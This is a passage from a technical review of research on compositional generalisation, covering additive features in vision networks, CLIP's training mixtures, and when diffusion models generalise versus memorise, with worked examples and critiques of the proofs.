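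Uselis and colleagues measured accuracy on the test combinations after every epoch and reported each network's score at its best checkpoint, which further hides the timing. They did this to give the networks the most favourable conditions. It makes the failures more convincing, but the successes are upper limits, because someone with no pictures of the unseen combinations couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

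Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, avoided the problem in more than 5,000 training runs by choosing checkpoints on a held-out tenth of the training data. Selection rules designed for new combinations did no better. The researchers also found that, with the numbers of pictures and combinations fixed, accuracy depended on how closely the unseen combinations resembled seen ones, an effect that a two-property grid can't reveal. For example, a network is more accurate on a small blue cube if it has seen small blue balls than if every training picture shares at most one of the three properties with the cube.

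### Filling in the missing cells

At high coverage, the features were close to additive, meaning that a picture's features are the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape:

features(red triangle) = v(red) + v(triangle)

Additive features make new combinations predictable. Suppose that one of the numbers in the feature list has these values for six seen combinations of three colours and three shapes (the numbers are invented):

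| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 | 21 | ? |
| Green | ? | 24 | 54 |
| Blue | 12 | ? | 52 |

Going from a green square to a green triangle adds 30. If the features are additive, the same change adds 30 to a red square:

red triangle = 21 + (54 − 24) = 51

green circle = 24 + (11 − 21) = 14

blue square = 12 + (21 − 11) = 22

The same calculation works for every number in the list. It is the parallelogram argument from addition with learned positions, applied to pictures.

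Uselis and colleagues generalise this in a proposition. If the features are exactly additive and the 2n vectors for colours and shapes together span 2n − 1 dimensions, then two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly. The condition on dimensions keeps colour and shape separable. With only one number per picture, a red shape and a blue one could easily have the same value.

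Their proof contains a small slip. It treats the 2n seen cells as 2n independent equations, but one is always redundant. In the example, the red circle, green square and blue triangle add up to 11 + 24 + 52 = 87, and so do the other three seen cells, 21 + 54 + 12, because each group contains every colour and every shape once. Five cells would therefore have been enough. The equations don't fully determine the vectors, since adding a constant to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector changes no sum. The proof's convention that each property's vectors average to zero makes them unique, but the predictions are the same without it.

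A more serious gap is that the proposition mentions any two combinations per value, whereas the proof uses only the diagonal band, in which all the seen cells are linked. With three values, two combinations per value always link up. With four, they may not:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | | |
| Green | seen | seen | | |
| Blue | | | seen | seen |
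| Yellow | | | seen | seen |

Every colour and shape appears twice, but no seen cell connects the two blocks. Adding any vector t to red and green and subtracting it from circle and square leaves all eight seen cells unchanged but shifts the features of a red triangle by t. The seen cells therefore don't determine where red triangles lie, and any classifier fitted to them will mislabel red triangles for some t. The averaging convention doesn't rule this out, because an opposite shift in the other block satisfies it. The proposition is too general as worded, because it needs the seen cells to form one connected set.

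Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove the exact rule for two properties. Two seen cells are linked if they share a row or a column. Each connected group determines every cell where its rows and columns cross, and no others. This is close to the connected support that Redhardt and colleagues required of training tasks. Random sampling usually provides it, because the number of random cells needed to determine a whole grid of n² cells grows only about as fast as n log n.

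Connected data isn't enough in practice either. Mahajan and colleagues simulated four clouds of points at the corners of a square and left one corner out of training. The other three corners are connected and determine the fourth, yet an ordinary classifier put its boundaries in the wrong place for the missing corner. A classifier based on additivity, and adjusted to give all four groups equal prior probability, put them in the right place.

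The proposition also assumes that the features are already additive, which is the hardest part to achieve. Two combinations per value are then enough, but the networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only when they were trained on more than about three quarters of the grid. The result is therefore little guide to how much data a new network needs. It is more relevant to a network that already has good features from earlier training on other pictures.

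### Features from CLIP and DINO

CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and the DINO models were trained on images alone. Uselis and colleagues used the calculation above to test whether such models already have additive features. With k = 2, they averaged each model's features over the pictures in each seen cell, solved for the colour and shape vectors, and used those vectors to classify the unseen combinations.

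On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property, and all the models did so for the backgrounds in PUG. CLIP was best at colours, while DINOv2 was best at shape, size and orientation. No model reached the perfect accuracy that exactly additive features would give.

They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the frozen features and increased the coverage. These are the accuracies on unseen combinations in FunnySprites for probes with two hidden layers:

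| Source of the features | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINO, large transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

The ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 80 per cent at the highest coverage, with nearly all the combinations in its training set. The large DINO transformer did slightly better with half the combinations. Pre-training reduced the need for coverage but didn't remove it. Purely linear probes did worse in most cases, by 9 points for the large DINO transformer at 93 per cent coverage, so some of the information is in a form that simple addition doesn't capture.

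A follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proves that additive features are necessary under strong conditions. The theorem assumes that each property has two values, that gradient descent trains a linear classifier on fixed features, and that the classifier gives exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on. The features must then be additive, and the change from one colour to the other must be at right angles to the change from one shape to the other. Real classifiers' probabilities match only approximately across training sets, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

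The same paper measures how far current models are from that ideal. Across the CLIP, DINO and SigLIP families (SigLIP is another image–text model), sums of separate parts explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the features relevant to the task, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a network with random parameters. Models with more additive features were also more accurate on unseen combinations when probes were trained on a tenth of the grid. That correlation held over a very wide range of coverage, but the models differed in size, training data and method, so a generally better model could score higher on both measures without one causing the other. Testing whether more varied pre-training produces more additive features would require changing the mixture of images that a model like CLIP trains on.

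## Image-text models and image generators

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches and other styles, because probing a finished CLIP model can't show how its training images shaped it.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector. Each training step takes a batch of n images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. The loss for image i is

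−ln( e^(sᵢᵢ/T) / (e^(sᵢ₁/T) + … + e^(sᵢₙ/T)) )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and T is a scaling constant. It falls when the image's vector moves closer to its own caption than to the others, and a matching term does the same for each caption. To classify a picture, the model compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the most similar.

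### Adding styles to the training mixture

Kempf and colleagues tested their models on 15 classes, including bananas, lions and saxophones, in one of five styles. The models had to choose among 345 classes. Every training mixture contained photographs of all the classes, and the mixtures were of comparable size. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Training mixture | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick doodles | Sketches |
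|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Plus the four other styles, nothing in the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, plus the other 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Plus the four other styles and the other 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

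A wider range of styles raised accuracy by about 11 points on sketches and 7 on clip art, even though the models had never seen either style. It made almost no difference on paintings. The paper's conclusion that varied styles are essential therefore rests mainly on two of the five test styles, and the researchers repeated the experiment with other networks and datasets only on those two. Which styles were included also mattered. Training on clip art and paintings raised accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm.

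The benefit also shrank when the starting collection was larger and more varied. With CC12M, a set of roughly 10 million captioned web images, the extra styles improved accuracy on sketches by only 3 points. CC12M already contains many sketches, and the added pictures made up a smaller share of the total.

### When partial exposure hurts

Training on sketches of 330 classes slightly lowered the model's accuracy on sketches of the other 15, from 30.1 to 28.1 per cent. The drop is small compared with the spread between runs, which was roughly 1 point, but a follow-up experiment makes the effect more convincing. When Kempf and colleagues replaced the training sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent.

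The researchers attribute this to a misleading clue, like the one in the coloured digits, where red pictures never showed a 6. If every training sketch shows one of 330 classes, a model can learn that a sketch is never a lion, and at test time it is biased towards the 330. Sketches of objects outside the list of answers let the model learn the style without biasing it towards any wrong answer on the list. The replacement sketches came from a different dataset, which could have helped for other reasons. But when the researchers kept those sketches in the mixture and gradually removed the 330 classes, accuracy rose fairly steadily, which supports their explanation.

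With CC12M, partial exposure did no harm as long as the mixture also contained the four other styles. The researchers suspect that the sketches and clip art already in CC12M had the same effect as their replacement sketches. But without the other styles, partial exposure still lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3 to 41.7 per cent, which this explanation doesn't account for.

Models failed to recognise doodles whenever the training mixture lacked doodles of the test classes. One model recognised 51 per cent of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 2 per cent of doodles from other classes. Removing "doodle" and similar terms from the captions brought the vectors for doodles closer to those for other pictures, but didn't improve accuracy on classes the model hadn't seen as doodles. Doodles still shared fewer active neurons with other pictures of the same class. The model seems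 to have learned doodles separately, so training on photographs of lions did little to help it recognise a doodle of one.

Kempf and colleagues plotted test accuracy at several epochs but didn't record when the models had fitted their training pairs, so the study didn't measure the delay between fitting and generalization.

### Objects that rarely appear together

Web collections also leave out many combinations of objects. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether CLIP is less accurate on unusual pairs even when both objects are common. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M and scored each pair by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

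PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

Suppose "muffin" and "rifle" each occur in one caption in 1,000. If the words were independent, one caption in a million would contain both, or 400 in the whole collection. If only 40 do, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is about −2.3.

Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures. CLIP had to identify one object in each picture, which also contained a second object or property. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 per cent of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the highest. They report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy. This must be a correlation between group averages, because CLIP gets each picture either right or wrong and the gap is only 14 points. Average accuracy therefore rises very regularly with PMI, but PMI would be a poor guide to whether CLIP gets a particular picture right.

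The image generator might also draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie checked the effect on real photographs by pasting a small picture of a second object into each one. Accuracy again depended on the pair, with a gap of 10 points. Training CLIP further on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but hardly changed the pattern on the generated pictures. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap on generated pictures only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's vectors, had gaps of about 15 points on two sets of questions.

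These results don't prove that rare pairs in training cause the errors, because Qu and Xie didn't train CLIP on captions with different pairings. Part of the gap may also come from helpful context, since a fork is easier to guess beside a plate than beside a rifle. CLIP also doesn't need to have seen every pair. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests combinations of objects that never occurred together in training, and according to Qu and Xie, performance on them rises with the frequency of the individual objects. Qu and Xie tested only finished models, so their study can't show whether generalization was delayed.

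### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, the program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate the original image or, equivalently, the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

With a limited training set, the estimate that minimises the training error has an exact formula. For a noisy image x and noise of size σ, it is an average of the training images xᵢ, each weighted by

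e^(−|x − xᵢ|² / (2σ²))

Suppose each "image" is a single number, the training set contains only −1 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.3. The best estimate is 0.29 when the noise level σ is 1, 0.83 when σ is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.2. As the noise shrinks, the estimate approaches the nearest training example. A network that learned this formula perfectly would therefore reproduce training images.

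Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, regard full memorisation and generalisation as incompatible in diffusion models, because a diffusion model generalises only if it stops short of the best possible fit to its training data. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training example and still answer new ones correctly, and grokking depends on this.

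### Generalise first, memorise later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when each kind of behaviour begins. They trained networks of 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

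Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began at a step roughly proportional to the number of training images n:

steps until copying begins ≈ 300 × n

That is about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and 3 million with 10,000. By these figures, the two times would be equal at roughly 330 images. Doubling the network's width about halved both times, so the number of images at which they are equal hardly changed.

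Larger training sets delay copying even when the network sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to n, the number of training images.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality with colour photographs and with a diffusion model for text. They attribute this to how much each example contributes to the training error. Features shared by all the images affect the whole error, so the network learns them at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the training set, n. The details needed to reproduce one image affect only that image's share of the error, which is 1/n, so doubling n halves that share and doubles the time needed to learn the details. They prove a lower bound of this form for kernel methods, and their experiments suggest that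 it also holds for networks whose features change.

They also checked that the early phase is real generalisation by training two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and starting both from the same noise. Until copying began, the models produced nearly identical faces, so both must have learned what the two sets had in common. After that, each model's output became more like its own training images.

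Diffusion models generalise before they memorise, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. More data slows memorisation in both cases. In a classifier that memorises first, this brings memorisation and generalisation closer together, as in Song and Ye's experiments on division, but in a diffusion model it moves them further apart. The delay measured in the diffusion studies is the time before memorisation. Models that learned regression tasks from context also generalised first, although the time before they switched to memorising grew more slowly than the number of tasks.

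### Too little data for the rule

Whether a model first learns the rule or memorises the training set also depends on how hard the rule is. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on grids of 36 black or white cells, divided into equal groups. Each group had to satisfy a parity rule, so changing any single cell broke it. With 4,096 training grids, the models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The time to memorise hardly depended on the rule but grew with the number of training grids N, approximately as 35 × N^1.14.

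For groups of six, the amount of data determined whether the models learned the rule at all:

| Training grids | Memorisation begins, by the formula | Rule for groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about step 95,000 | not learned |
| 2,048 | about step 210,000 | not learned |
| 4,096 | about step 460,000 | learned |
| 16,384 | after the end of training at step 1,000,000 | learned |

With the two smaller sets, the models memorised the training data but hadn't learned the rule by the end of training. A classifier that memorises first might grok later. The main runs used no weight decay, so they don't rule out late generalisation under other settings.

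GPT-type models, which generated the cells one at a time, also learned the easier rules before memorising, so this order is not specific to diffusion. They did both much sooner than the diffusion models. With 4,096 grids, the formula fitted to the GPT-type models puts memorisation at about step 6,700.

This generalisation was limited, however. A group of six has only 32 valid patterns, and a training set of 4,096 grids contains nearly 25,000 groups, so every valid pattern appeared many times in training. The new grids mostly combined those patterns in new ways.

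Favero and colleagues found a similar threshold with strings generated by an invented grammar. The model needed about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. With fewer, it produced fully valid strings only once it was copying training strings, whereas with 16,384 it produced new valid strings well before it copied any. With a deeper grammar, a model trained on too little data learned the local rules but not those linking distant parts of a string.

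A diffusion model may never memorise if its training set exceeds a second, larger threshold, because it has too few parameters to represent every training image. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) also finds a critical training-set size for memorisation that depends on the number of parameters. Below such a threshold, memorisation starts earlier for some images than for others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models reproduced common training examples sooner, on average, than rare ones.

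### Counting spheres

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on scenes with several objects. The training pictures come from MOSAIC, a program that renders simple scenes for three tasks. One task specifies the colours of a sphere and a cube, another the direction from one sphere to another, and the third the number of spheres, from one to ten. The researchers trained diffusion models of about 90 million parameters on 2,000 to 100,000 pictures and used separate classifiers to check the results.

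The models got colours and directions right more than 90 per cent of the time at every dataset size. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, much worse with 10,000 and 50,000, and better again with 100,000. With 2,000, the models were mostly copying. The two middle datasets were too large to memorise but too small for the models to learn to count from.

Making some numbers of spheres much rarer than others had little effect. The complexity of the scenes mattered more, because a picture of ten spheres has ten positions that can vary, and the training set has to cover far more arrangements than for one or two spheres. Two further experiments support this explanation. Adding objects to the colour and direction tasks lowered accuracy with 10,000 pictures, though less than in counting. Restricting the spheres to a fixed circular layout greatly improved counting at every dataset size.

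The researchers then withheld some pairings of two properties, such as a colour and a number. They trained on between 20 and 100 per cent of the pairings in a ten-by-ten grid, keeping the total number of pictures about the same. Accuracy on the withheld pairings fell as coverage fell, most sharply for directions and least for colours. More pictures helped on all three tasks but didn't make up for low coverage. Uselis and colleagues found the same for networks that recognise pictures, except that extra pictures didn't help on their smallest grids.

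Jeong and colleagues tracked accuracy during training but didn't measure a delay between fitting and generalising. In the counting task with 10,000 pictures, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the training error kept falling, and the model failed first on the largest numbers. Counting also got worse when they trained Stable Diffusion 3, a large published image generator, on about 1,500 pictures that were more realistic. They report no late recovery in either case.

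### More classes, more copying

Greater variety in the training set can increase memorisation. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on equally large sets of 3D objects from 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes. Memorisation increased moderately with the number of classes.

Their measure has to separate copying from good quality, which standard scores often fail to do. Marion and Wu found that the usual distances between generated images and real ones were almost the same for training and test images, even while their models went from producing new images to copying. Pu and colleagues instead compare generated shapes with real shapes that the model has never seen:

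1. For each generated shape, find the distance to the most similar training shape, based on silhouettes from ten viewpoints.
2. Do the same for each real held-out shape.
3. Rank all the distances together and calculate a standardised score, Z_U, for the difference between the two groups.

Suppose the generated shapes have distances of 2, 3 and 5, and the held-out shapes have distances of 4, 6 and 7. The generated shape is closer to the training set in eight of the nine comparisons, and Z_U is about −1.5. A score below zero suggests memorisation, because the generated shapes are closer to the training set than new real shapes usually are. A positive score could mean that the shapes are new or just badly formed, so the researchers compare Z_U only between models of similar quality. They also keep the number of shapes fixed, since the score depends on it.

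The result contradicts an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, in which more classes reduced memorisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Pu and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used at most 2,000 images from a much less varied collection. But the two studies also differ in the kind of data, the networks and the measure of copying, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

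A likely reason for the increase is that each class had fewer examples. Going from 16 classes to 100 while keeping the total number of shapes fixed leaves each class with about a sixth as many on average. Pu and colleagues also found that more detailed prompts increased memorisation, which they similarly attribute to fewer training shapes matching each prompt. They didn't test this explanation for the number of classes, which would require adding classes while keeping the number of shapes in each one constant.

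This explanation would also fit the finding that variety helped in the coloured-shape experiments, where a new combination gave the network another example of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. But a new class of objects may share little with the existing classes, so adding it leaves fewer examples of those classes without teaching the model much about them.

Pu and colleagues tracked one model trained on 16 classes. Its quality on new prompts levelled off at around 200,000 steps, and further training mainly increased memorisation. They didn't measure how the number of classes affects timing.
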